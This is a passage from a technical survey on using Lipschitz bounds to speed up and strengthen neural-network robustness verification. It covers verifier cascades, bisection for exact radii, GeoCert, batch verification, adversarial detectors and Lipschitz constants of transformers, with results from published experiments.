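| 160 fast and 240 slow, as in a random selection | 14,480 s | 40% |
| 400 slow | 24,000 s | 66% |

These figures leave out the time the filter itself takes. At 8 milliseconds per query, checking the batch takes 8 seconds. In the first case, the filter therefore saves time only if computing L takes less than 192 seconds. If that one-off computation took 17 minutes, the whole process would be slower with the filter than without it.

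The formula would be exact if T_2 were the verifier's average time on the queries that reach it. In the first case that average is 60 seconds, not 36.2, but the user can't measure it without knowing which queries the filter will pass on.

The first case is often the most realistic with a modern branch-and-bound verifier. Such a verifier starts with its own fast check, and an input with a large margin is likely to pass both that check and the Lipschitz filter.

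The slowest queries are often robust ones with ε close to the exact radius, and a Lipschitz filter is unlikely to settle these. For example, a Lipschitz bound that is 20 per cent too large certifies at most 83 per cent of the exact radius, so the filter can't settle a query where ε is 99 per cent of that radius.

However, the filter can also settle queries that take the verifier a long time. For at least 61.5 per cent of the images tested on Chiu and colleagues' ConvSmall network, for example, the product of layer norms certified the image and β-CROWN did not, although β-CROWN averaged 257 seconds per image.

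The SDP that Maleki and colleagues use also takes longer on robust inputs, because it stops as soon as it fails to rule out one rival class. At ε = 0.1, it certified every input that the LP had certified, so each of those inputs would have needed all nine runs. Skipping them therefore saves at least the average SDP time per input.

Some queries designed to be hard for verifiers are easy for a Lipschitz bound. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* includes a deep convolutional network in which each block multiplies the size of a change, measured with p = ∞, by at most a fixed factor λ < 1. With λ = 0.5, ten blocks reduce a change of 0.1 to less than 0.0001. Adding blocks gives a verifier a larger network to analyse but reduces the product of the blocks' Lipschitz constants.

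A user can estimate the saving in advance by running both the filter and the verifier on a random sample of queries, then adding up the verifier's time on those the filter settled. In the example batch, a sample of 50 queries would take about half an hour. If the verifier has a time limit, a query that reaches the limit counts as taking that full time. The filter may also answer some of these queries when the verifier never would.

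### When filtering pays

A Lipschitz filter is most likely to save time under these conditions:

- The verifier spends a long time on the queries the filter settles, either because it has no fast check of its own or because that check is loose for the norm in question.
- Training has kept the Lipschitz bound small. On the ordinarily trained networks that Leino and colleagues tested, the filter would have settled nothing.
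- Many inputs have an exact radius well above ε, so that even a somewhat loose bound can certify them.
- The batch is large enough to repay the cost of computing L, or that cost is only a few seconds.
- Checking an input takes much less time than the verifier's fastest runs.
- The user needs answers for several values of ε, which a single certified radius may settle together.

If the verifier spends most of the total time on the queries left after filtering, speeding it up will help more than improving the filter. One way to do this is to verify similar inputs together.

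### Several verifiers on one network

Combining several sound verifiers on the same network can't produce a false certificate, because each "robust" answer is a proof that the network keeps its prediction throughout the ball. That proof remains valid even if another verifier fails to find one. The cascade therefore certifies every input that at least one of its stages would certify.

This is true only if every stage that can certify an input is sound, which rules out CLEVER scores and LipSDP-Network bounds as filters.

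All stages must also check the same network, including its preprocessing. A Lipschitz bound computed for a simplified or retrained copy can't be relied on for the original, even if the two networks usually agree.

### Several networks in one cascade

A different kind of cascade combines several networks, each with its own certifier. For each input, it returns the prediction of the first network whose certifier succeeds. If none succeeds, it returns the last network's prediction without a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that such a cascade can be unsound even if every certifier in it is sound.

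A small example with one input x and ε = 1 shows how this happens. Network 1 predicts "dog" when x is below 0 and "cat" when x is above 0. Network 2 does the same, but with its boundary at −3. For both networks, the certified radius is the exact distance from x to the boundary.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | dog, radius 0.5, not certified | cat, radius 2.5, certified | cat, certified |
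| −1.2 | dog, radius 1.2, certified | not used | dog, certified |

The two inputs are 0.7 apart, but the cascade certifies different labels for them at ε = 1. Both networks' certificates are correct. Network 2 predicts "cat" everywhere within 1 of −0.5, but the cascade uses network 1 at −1.2. A sound certificate for the cascade would also have to show that switching networks doesn't change the label anywhere in the ball.

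Mangal and colleagues tested this on cascades that Wong and co-authors had published in 2018, with two to seven networks each. Their attack looks for a nearby input at which the cascade switches to a network that predicts a different label. These are five of the 15 cascades they tested:

| Dataset, norm and ε | Best single network, verified accuracy | Cascade, claimed verified accuracy | Claimed certificates broken | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
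|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, p = ∞, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, p = ∞, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, p = 2, 1.58 | 43.52% | 75.58% | 44.72% | 43.46% |
| CIFAR-10, p = ∞, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 2, 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% |

On MNIST with p = ∞, the cascades were far less robust than a single network. In all seven CIFAR-10 cascades, accuracy under attack stayed above the best single network's verified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't support Mangal and colleagues' conclusion that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than that verified accuracy. These cascades may be more robust than their best network, but their certificates can't show whether this is true, and a stronger attack could lower their accuracy.

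They also propose a sound alternative based on voting among the networks. The ensemble certifies the winning label only if that label's certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Certified votes can't change within the ball, so the winner would stay ahead even if every uncertified vote went to the same rival.

Voting can certify more inputs than any single network, depending on how the networks' sets of certified inputs overlap. Suppose three networks each certify a different 50 of 100 inputs, and 75 inputs have certificates from exactly two networks. If the two networks that certify each input agree on its label, the vote certifies all 75.

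The published networks don't overlap like this, because Wong and co-authors trained each later network only on the examples that earlier ones couldn't certify. With equal votes, verified accuracy on the first MNIST cascade in the table fell to 0.01 per cent. Learned voting weights restored it to 95.54 per cent by giving almost all the weight to the first network. Mangal and colleagues also trained three networks independently on the full dataset, but these were too similar for voting to help. Equal voting reached 95.56 per cent, against 95.61 per cent for the best single network.

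## Finding exact radii for many inputs

A query at one ε shows whether an input passes, but not by how much. Bosman, Berger and colleagues point out in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that two networks with similar robust accuracy at one ε can differ greatly in how much perturbation beyond that ε their inputs tolerate. Measuring this requires the exact robustness radius of every input, and finding each radius takes several queries.

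### Bisection and its starting point

Most complete verifiers only determine whether a network is robust at a given ε, so the usual way to find the radius is bisection. The program keeps a lower end, where the network is robust, and an upper end, where a counterexample exists, and queries the midpoint. If the network is robust there, the midpoint becomes the new lower end. Otherwise, the program lowers the upper end to the distance between the input and the counterexample, which may be smaller than the midpoint. The search stops when the gap between the ends is no larger than the required precision. Some exact solvers, like the one in *LEVIS*, minimise the distance to a counterexample directly, but bisection works with any complete verifier.

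A Lipschitz radius is a valid lower end, and a successful attack gives a valid upper end. Each query halves the gap, so a search from a to b with precision δ takes at most log₂((b − a)/δ) queries, rounded up. For an upper end of 0.1 and a precision of 0.001, the counts are:

| Lower end | Gap, in steps of 0.001 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 6 |
| 0.08 | 20 | 5 |
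| 0.09 | 10 | 4 |

A Lipschitz radius therefore saves few queries unless it is a large fraction of the upper end of the search interval. The lower end must be at least 0.036 to reduce the count to 6. For the ordinarily trained classifier that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, bisecting between the median certified radius of 0.012 and the median adversarial distance of 0.97 takes 10 queries at a precision of 0.001, the same number as starting from zero.

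Bisection makes few queries at small ε. If the exact radius is 0.03 and each counterexample lies at the edge of the ball, a search from 0 to 0.1 queries 0.05, 0.025, 0.0375, 0.0313, 0.0281, 0.0297 and 0.0305. A Lipschitz radius of 0.01 is smaller than all seven, so it settles none of them.

When the ε values come from a fixed list, the verifier can skip every value below the Lipschitz radius. Suppose the list is 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, and the radius is 0.045. A verifier that would otherwise run on all ten values can then skip four. The radius saves less if a program bisects the list, which works because a network that is robust at 0.06 is also robust at every smaller value. Bisection takes at most four queries without the Lipschitz radius and at most three with it.

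### Lipschitz bounds inside the search

GeoCert, the algorithm in Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis's *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), finds the exact radius by searching outwards from the input. It uses Lipschitz bounds throughout the search, not just to choose the starting point.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides, called facets. Within a region, every unit either stays on or stays off, so the network is linear there. Jordan and colleagues prove that neighbouring regions fit together along whole facets, so crossing a facet leads to exactly one new region. In almost all networks, each crossing switches a single ReLU. GeoCert works as follows:

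1. Put the facets of the region that contains x into a queue, and give each a number called its potential.
2. Take out the facet with the smallest potential.
3. If this facet lies on the decision boundary, stop. Its distance from x is the exact radius.
4. Otherwise, add the facets of the region on the other side and return to step 2.

The simplest potential is the distance from x to the facet. With this choice, GeoCert has to open every region that comes within the exact radius of x. The Lipschitz version of the potential at a point y is

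φ(y) = ‖y − x‖ + min over j ≠ c of m_j(y)/L_j

and a facet's potential is the smallest value of φ on it. The added term is r(y), the radius that the Lipschitz bounds certify around y. No decision boundary lies closer to y than that, so GeoCert can postpone facets where every margin is large.

This potential still gives the exact radius. On the decision boundary one margin is zero, so φ equals the distance from x. Along a straight line away from x, φ never decreases, because a step of size s adds s to the distance and lowers each m_j/L_j by at most s. The line from x to any boundary point outside the opened regions crosses a facet still in the queue, and φ at the crossing is at most the distance from x to that point. So when a boundary facet has the smallest potential in the queue, no boundary point can be nearer.

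By the same argument, the smallest potential in the queue is always a certified lower bound on the exact radius, so a user can stop GeoCert at any time and keep a valid radius. This bound starts at φ(x) = r(x) or higher and never decreases.

For example, suppose a two-class network has one input t and the margin 2 − t. Units switch at ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5 and so on, without changing the slope of the margin. The search starts at t = 0 with a Lipschitz bound of 2, twice the true constant, so r(0) = 1. The potentials are:

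| Facet | Distance | Margin | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 (decision boundary) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

With distance alone, GeoCert crosses three facets on each side before it reaches the boundary at 2. With the Lipschitz potential, it crosses three on the right but only one on the left, where the margin grows. With the true Lipschitz constant of 1, it would cross none on the left.

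The Lipschitz potential makes each facet slower to process. Computing the distance to a facet takes one linear or quadratic program, but computing the potential takes one for each rival class, because it is a minimum over rivals. Jordan and colleagues save time by starting each program from the previous one's solution. They also use the distance to any known counterexample to discard facets that are too far away and to restrict the Lipschitz bounds to a smaller region, which tightens them.

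They tested GeoCert on 128 images of the digits 1 and 7, using two small networks with 70 and 40 hidden units. They compared it with Fast-Lip, whose local Lipschitz bounds GeoCert uses, and with a mixed-integer program (MIP) that also finds the exact radius. The values are averages:

| Network and norm | Fast-Lip radius | Exact radius | GeoCert time | MIP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 units, p = ∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
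| 40 units, p = ∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 units, p = 2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 units, p = 2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

MIP was faster in all four tests, by a factor of up to about 6. Fast-Lip took about 0.01 seconds and certified a radius that was 71 to 83 per cent of the exact one. Starting bisection from a radius this close would also reduce the number of queries. With an upper end of 0.2 and a precision of 0.001, bisection needs 6 queries from a lower end of 0.136, compared with 8 from zero.

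GeoCert did better when neither exact method had time to finish. Jordan and colleagues gave each method five minutes per image on a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, and reported the certified radii for five random images:

| Image | MIP | Fast-Lip | GeoCert | GeoCert's gain over Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.78 | 2.25 | 26% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 3% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 8% |
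| 4 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.50 | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.87 | 2.40 | 28% |

This comparison favours GeoCert, because the MIP search tried only radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not return a value in between. On images 2 and 3, five minutes of MIP search certified a smaller radius than Fast-Lip alone. A search that started from the Fast-Lip radius could not have returned a smaller one, so the Lipschitz radius is useful as a fallback even when it saves no queries.

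### Running several radii in parallel

Bosman and colleagues collect the radii of many inputs into what they call a robustness distribution. For each input, they search a grid of values for the critical ε, the largest perturbation at which the network provably keeps the correct class.

The k-binary search method runs k queries at different values of ε in parallel and stops any that another answer makes redundant. With k = 3, for example, the program might query 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075 together. If the answer at 0.05 is "robust" and arrives first, the answer at 0.025 must be "robust" too, so the program stops that query and starts a new one at a more useful value. This helps most when running times are unpredictable, since one slow query no longer delays the whole search.

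If all three queries in a round finish, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size. Reducing a gap of 0.1 to 0.001 then takes 4 rounds instead of 7 successive queries, but up to 12 queries in total. The method can shorten the wait while using more computation.

Bosman and colleagues measured the distributions for 12 fully connected digit classifiers under p = ∞. For 11 of them, a statistical test supported a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of inputs with large radii. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Adversarial training generally increased both the radii and the computation needed for verification, so a larger radius does not necessarily make the search easier.

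A Lipschitz check can run before this search without interfering with it. In the example, a certified radius of 0.03 settles the query at 0.025 in advance, which frees a processor to test another value. The check can also provide a lower bound on the exact radius for inputs on which the verifier runs out of time or memory. Bosman and colleagues found that, for some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to produce reliable distributions of radii.

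Lipschitz radii alone could give a rough distribution after one forward pass per input. Counting the correctly classified inputs with r(x) above each ε gives verified robust accuracy at every ε. But comparisons between networks can be misleading, because a looser bound makes a network look less robust than it is.

### Reusing conflicts from earlier queries

The queries in a bisection use the same input and differ only in ε, so a verifier that starts afresh each time repeats much of its work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid some of this repetition.

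A branch-and-bound verifier splits a query by assuming that chosen ReLUs are on or off. When it proves that no counterexample fits a set of assumptions, it can record that set as a conflict. For example, it might record that no counterexample in the ball has unit 3 on and unit 7 off. Any smaller ball around the same input lies inside the first one, so the conflict remains valid there. If a query on the smaller ball assumes that unit 3 is on, a logic solver immediately deduces that unit 7 must be on, and the verifier skips the branch where unit 7 is off.

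A query can reuse conflicts only from queries at larger radii, which limits how much bisection can reuse. Bisection always picks a new radius above those already proved robust and below those found not robust. Apart from queries that time out, all the reusable conflicts therefore come from queries that ended in "not robust". Those queries stop at the first counterexample and may leave much of the search space unexplored. A proof of robustness has to cover every branch, but its conflicts can't be reused because every later query is at a larger radius.

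Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and searched for the radii of 1,000 MNIST test images, to a precision of 0.001 for p = ∞:

| Method | Average time per image | Radii found within the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without reuse | 315.6 s | 160 |
| With reuse | 233.5 s | 185 |

With reuse, the search ran 1.35 times as fast and found 25 more radii, but 815 of the 1,000 searches still did not finish. The verifier recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, but these cut off a branch or fixed a unit only about 8 times.

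Elsaleh and colleagues measured a larger speed-up, 1.92 times, on a different task, in which the verifier repeatedly splits the input region into smaller parts. Each part lies inside the one it was split from, so the verifier can reuse all the conflicts it found in the larger part.

A Lipschitz filter should work well with conflict reuse, because it removes queries at small ε that would have returned "robust", and bisection can't reuse conflicts from those. An attack lowers the upper end of the bisection interval, which removes some of the "not robust" queries that supply conflicts. It may still save time overall, since the verifier no longer has to run those queries.

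Conflicts proved for one input cannot be reused for another. The ball around the second input is usually not inside the ball around the first, so the conflicts may be false there.

### Verifying similar inputs together

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier that shares work between inputs. It checks many inputs at the same ε for p = ∞, grouping those that switch nearly the same ReLUs on and off, even if the images look different.

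BaVerLy first analyses each ball separately up to a middle layer, where it computes a range for each unit's output. These ranges form one box per ball. BaVerLy then solves a single mixed-integer program over the remaining layers for the whole group. Each box has a 0-or-1 variable, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1, which restricts the program to values inside one of the boxes.

If the program finds no counterexample, every ball in the group is robust. If it finds one, the variable that equals 1 identifies the ball containing the counterexample. The counterexample may be false, because the box can contain values that no input in the ball produces. BaVerLy therefore checks that ball separately through the whole network, sets its variable to 0, and continues with the rest of the group. It also estimates during the run which group sizes work best, up to a limit of 4 or 8 depending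 on the network.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify, which checks the balls one at a time. Each test used the first 100 test images of a single class. Four of the 20 tests were:

| Network, ε and class | Robust, of those correctly classified | MIPVerify | BaVerLy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 units, 0.03, digit 1 | 96 of 100 | 23.6 h | 5.8 h | 4.1 |
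| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 units, 0.03, digit 2 | 79 of 90 | 8.8 h | 5.7 h | 1.5 |
| MNIST, ConvMed, 0.03, digit 0 | 99 of 99 | 27.2 h | 8.0 h | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed, 0.001, class 0 | 37 of 39 | 2.6 h | 1.1 h | 2.4 |

The average speed-up over all 20 tests was 2.3. The speed-up was between 1.4 and 2.6 on the first 100 test images, which were of mixed classes and which BaVerLy still had to group by class.

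Running a Lipschitz filter before BaVerLy would remove many of the inputs that BaVerLy handles most efficiently. The balls that BaVerLy proved robust in groups had larger margins than those it had to check separately, and a global Lipschitz bound also certifies the inputs with the largest margins. In the first two rows of the table, the speed-up was much larger for the digit with more robust inputs, which fits this explanation.

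The savings from the two methods therefore can't simply be multiplied. In the first row, MIPVerify averages about 850 seconds per image and BaVerLy about 207. Each image that a Lipschitz filter settles first would save roughly that long, and probably less, because the filter would tend to remove the easy images. The filter would also leave a smaller set with fewer similar pairs. In a separate test, BaVerLy's time per image fell by about half when the set grew from 10 images to 100.

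The filter removes more queries when ε is smaller. The networks in the table were trained adversarially, which does not keep the product of layer norms small, so a global bound might settle few queries at ε = 0.03. The test of set sizes used a much smaller ε of 0.00001. On the convolutional MNIST network that Shi and colleagues measured, the plain product of layer norms is 80,240, which certifies an input with a margin of 10 to a radius of 0.00006, six times that ε. If BaVerLy's networks have similar bounds, a Lipschitz check could settle many of those queries in seconds.

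BaVerLy is also harder to use in a radius search, because different inputs soon need different values of ε. If every search starts with the interval from 0 to 0.1 and queries the midpoint, all the inputs share the first query at 0.05, then split between 0.025 and 0.075, and so on. Using each input's Lipschitz radius as the lower end of its interval would break up even these groups. Keeping the shared values and skipping those below each input's radius would be better.

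### Queries close to the exact radius

A precise search always ends near the exact radius. In the example with an exact radius of 0.03, bisection has to prove robustness at 0.0297, 99 per cent of that radius. Few Lipschitz bounds are tight enough to settle such a query.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* includes 31 queries of this kind. An integer program first computed each exact radius, and the test then set ε slightly below it, so the correct answer is always "robust". Five verifiers had 600 seconds for each query:

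| Verifier | Certified, of 31 | Average time | Missed | Timeouts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 242 s | 12 | 12 |
| Marabou | 19 | 229 s | 12 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 127 s | 4 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 19 | 99 s | 12 | 5 |
| nnenum | 24 | 136 s | 7 | 7 |

The last column is derived from the average times, which count each timeout as 600 seconds. PyRAT's total for 31 queries is about 3,070 seconds, so at most five queries timed out, and at least seven of its misses were wrong answers or errors. Several verifiers returned "not robust" when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius, mainly because of their numerical tolerances.

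Other robust queries in the same test were much easier. All five verifiers certified all 50 queries on the deep convolutional networks whose blocks shrink every change in their input. The average time per query ranged from 2 seconds with nnenum to 232 seconds with NeuralSAT. Running a Lipschitz filter first, which could settle all 50, would save about 3.2 hours with NeuralSAT but less than two minutes with nnenum.

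A wrong "not robust" at 0.999 of the exact radius does little harm in bisection, since it makes the final radius only about 0.1 per cent too small. A wrong "robust" can do more harm. For example, if the exact radius is 0.03 and the verifier wrongly approves 0.05, the search never goes below 0.05 again. The stress-test also found a bug that made one popular verifier give false "robust" answers, and its developers have since fixed it.

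Users can avoid many of the hardest queries by accepting a wider gap. With an upper end of 0.1, a precision of 0.01 takes 4 queries instead of 7. The three skipped queries usually test radii that are among the closest to the exact radius.

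## Large pretrained networks and transformers

A Lipschitz filter does worst on large pretrained classifiers whose training did not limit their Lipschitz constant. On a typical one, it settles no queries. Standard transformers are even harder, because their attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant.

### Bounds for ImageNet classifiers

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded the Lipschitz constant of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. Their upper bound was the product of the layer norms, and their lower bound was the steepest slope at any of 200,000 images. The upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower bound. Even before training, with random weights, the upper bound was around 10^27.

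With L = 10^27, the bound certifies a Euclidean radius of about 7 × 10^−27 for an image with a margin of 10. Researchers ask about far larger radii. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) lists ImageNet results for radii from 0.25 to 1.5, and other experiments start at 0.1. These are small changes to a photograph. ResNet-50 reads 150,528 pixel values, so a perturbation of size 1 spread evenly over them changes each by about two-thirds of one brightness level. Certifying ε = 0.1 would require a margin above 1.4 × 10^26, which no real classifier has, so the filter would settle none of the queries at these radii.

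Randomised smoothing can certify many images at the same radii. It takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many copies of an image with random noise added. *Denoised Smoothing* reports certified accuracies of 62 per cent at a radius of 0.25 and 39 per cent at 1.0 for the original version of the method with ResNet-50. These certificates apply to the majority vote and hold only with a chosen probability, so they can't settle a query about the network itself.

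### Two causes of a small radius

The certified radius can be small because the computed bound is far above the true Lipschitz constant, or because the true constant is large compared with the margins. Better computation can fix only the loose bound. If the true constant is too large, the user has to retrain the network or use a verifier that doesn't assume the steepest slope everywhere.

Khromov and Singh give a small example with both problems. They trained a network with two inputs to separate three slightly overlapping classes, until it classified every training point correctly. The product of its layer norms was 389. The steepest slope among a million points spread densely over the input region was 144, near the decision boundary. For a margin of 10, the product certifies a radius of 0.018. Even the exact global constant would certify at most 0.049, because it must be at least 144.

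On large ImageNet networks, most of the excess seems to come from the computed bound. Khromov and Singh looked for steeper slopes in ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, by measuring the slope at a million mixtures of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes. The slopes at the mixtures were higher, but by less than a factor of two, which is negligible beside 40 orders of magnitude. The search could still have missed much steeper places, especially far from any image.

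Ordinary training also makes the network steeper. In a small fully connected network, the steepest slope at the training points grew 63-fold during training and the product of layer norms 66-fold. Brau and colleagues add that ordinary training does nothing to push the decision boundary away from the inputs, so a better estimate of L may still give radii too small to be useful.

A user can check for the second cause on a single image by dividing the margin by the size of the margin's gradient at that image. This is the ceiling used earlier in the search for a local radius. If it is below ε, no Lipschitz method can certify the query.

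### A detector for pretrained classifiers

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. They call the detector certified at ε if it rejects every adversarial example within ε of the original image.

Their certified condition comes from comparing the margins at both ends of an attack. Suppose the network labels x "cat" with margin q(x), and labels x̂ = x + δ "dog" with margin q(x̂). Between x and x̂, the lead of "cat" over "dog" falls from at least q(x) to at most −q(x̂). For Euclidean changes it can fall by at most √2·L‖δ‖, so

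q(x̂) ≤ √2·L‖δ‖ − q(x)

An adversarial example close to its original therefore has a small margin. The detector has no access to x, but q(x) is never negative, so it can safely refuse every input whose margin is at most √2·L·ε. This is equivalent to the triage rule, because the detector accepts exactly the inputs that the Lipschitz check certifies at ε, and every clean image it refuses corresponds to an undecided query.

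Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The rule rejected 10.5 per cent of clean images at ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent at ε = 1. A detector based on SortNet's certified radii rejected 22 and 100 per cent, respectively. The two rules are the same inequality when they use the same L, so the difference probably comes from how each calculates the radius.

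On an ordinary pretrained network, the product bound is so large that the rule would refuse everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace L with a local estimate L′. Their simpler detector works as follows:

1. Attack the input z for ten steps within distance ε, stopping if the label changes. Call the result z′.
2. Set L′ = (q(z) − q(z′))/(√2·ε), where both margins are for the class predicted at z.
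3. Refuse z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε.

Substituting L′ into the last step turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), so the Lipschitz estimate cancels out and the condition becomes q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an input exactly when the ten-step attack changes its label or produces a tie.

A second version moves from z to a nearby point with a larger margin and estimates the slope between that point and z′. It also refuses every input on which the attack succeeds and can refuse others.

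### What the estimate loses

Accepting an input now means only that a short attack failed, which doesn't prove robustness. Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on ImageNet against an attacker who maximizes the margin of a wrong class. At ε = 0.1, the simpler detector accepted 12.6 per cent of the resulting adversarial examples and the second version accepted 1 per cent. A triage program that treated acceptance as a certificate would have wrongly certified all the accepted inputs, since each lay within ε of an original image with a different label.

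The estimate does come with a conditional guarantee. For the simpler detector, refusal is certain if L′ is at least

L* = (q(x) + q(x̂))/(√2·‖x̂ − x‖)

Zhang and colleagues report the share of successful adversarial examples that meet the condition and are refused by the detector. With the second version, which uses a similar condition, this share is between 63 and 80 per cent on the pretrained ImageNet networks. But L* depends on the original image x, so only someone who already has x can check the condition. These figures don't measure the share of queries certified robust.

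Taking the largest of several slope estimates raises the share, from 20 to 87 per cent for the simpler detector at ε = 0.1. The largest sampled slope can still be below the true constant, so this doesn't restore the full guarantee.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses estimated local Lipschitz constants, here to calculate larger radii for smoothed classifiers. It presents the resulting accuracies as approximations rather than exact guarantees, and uses them to help explain why these classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates suggest.

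The simpler detector is still useful in triage, because its attack finds counterexamples. The results for ResNet-50 show how many queries attacks can settle when the Lipschitz check settles none. The longer attack is the one that looks for the largest wrong-class margin, and it takes 100 steps:

| ε | Settled by ten-step attack | Settled by 100-step attack | Undecided after 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
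| 0.1 | 9.0% | 14.1% | 85.9% |
| 0.3 | 24.6% | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| 0.5 | 34.4% | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.8% | 70.3% | 29.7% |

The last column also gives an upper limit on the share of images that a better bound could certify. At ε = 0.1, up to 86 per cent of the images might be robust, so the loose bound could be the main obstacle to certifying them. At ε = 1, at least 70 per cent are not robust, so no sound method could certify them. Stronger attacks would probably lower the limits at both radii.

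### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or square patches of an image. Each token is a list of numbers. A self-attention layer replaces every token with a weighted average of all the tokens, after some linear maps. In standard dot-product attention, the weights for a token are the softmax of its dot products with all the tokens.

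Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any L_p norm if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The problem appears when one token is near zero and the others are far apart. All the dot products of a zero token are zero, so its output is the average of the tokens. A slight change to that token shifts the attention weights towards some of the others, and the weights shift faster when those tokens are further apart.

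For example, suppose each token is a single number and the weight that token x_i gives to token x_j is proportional to e^(x_i·x_j). If the tokens are 0, s and −s, the output for the first token is 0, and its slope with respect to that token is (2s² + 1)/3. This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.05 moves its output from 0 to about 99. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant L holds for all inputs.

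The product of layer norms doesn't exist for a standard transformer over all inputs. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh could report only slopes measured at sample images, not an upper bound on the slope.

### Bounded inputs and altered attention

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that real inputs are bounded and uses a result by Castin and co-authors, who bound the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer when every token lies within a ball of radius r. Kim and colleagues warn that the constant then depends on the input range. In the example above, tokens between −R and R allow a slope of (2R² + 1)/3, so doubling R roughly quadruples the slope when R is large.

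A global bound for valid images must also limit the range of the tokens entering every attention layer. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which keeps this range small by rescaling each token to a standard size. But Brau and colleagues point out that layer normalisation can amplify changes without limit as the variance within a token approaches zero. Programs add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but if that constant is 10⁻⁶, the layer can still amplify a change by a factor of 1,000.

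Altering the attention layer can give it a finite constant for all inputs. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with minus the squared distance between tokens, and they use the same weight matrix for both tokens in the comparison. For p = 2, their bound for N tokens and H heads (parallel attention calculations), each of width w, is

√(N/w)·(4φ⁻¹(N − 1) + 1)·√(Σ ‖W_Q‖²‖W_V‖²)·‖W_O‖

where φ(x) = x·e^(x+1), W_Q, W_V and W_O are weight matrices, and the sum runs over the heads. The bound grows slightly faster than √N. For p = ∞, it grows only with the logarithm of N.

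Even this finite bound is too large to certify anything useful in a deep transformer. A common vision transformer has 197 tokens and 12 heads of width 64. If every weight matrix has norm 1, the formula gives about 82 for one attention layer. Adding 1 for the skip connection gives 83, and multiplying the bounds of twelve such layers gives about 10^23, without counting the network's other layers.

Newer designs aim for a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention layers from gradient flows, as does another 2026 design with 1-Lipschitz attention. A layer that moves its input a short enough step downhill on a smooth convex function can't increase the distance between two inputs. Convex potential layers work the same way.

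Keeping a transformer's Lipschitz bound small can greatly reduce its accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes language models trained with a Lipschitz bound enforced on the whole network. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4 per cent accuracy of an ordinary baseline required a bound of 10^264. This is only an upper bound, so the model's true constant may be much smaller.

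In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz-bounded transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

Local methods avoid the unbounded slope because only a limited range of token values can occur within ε of an image. Zhang and colleagues use this to justify applying their detectors to ViT-B/16, a pretrained vision transformer. Their ten-step attack changed the label of 2.8 per cent of clean images at ε = 0.1 and 25 per cent at ε = 1, compared with 9.0 and 54.8 per cent for ResNet-50. The transformer may be more robust, or this attack may be less effective against it.

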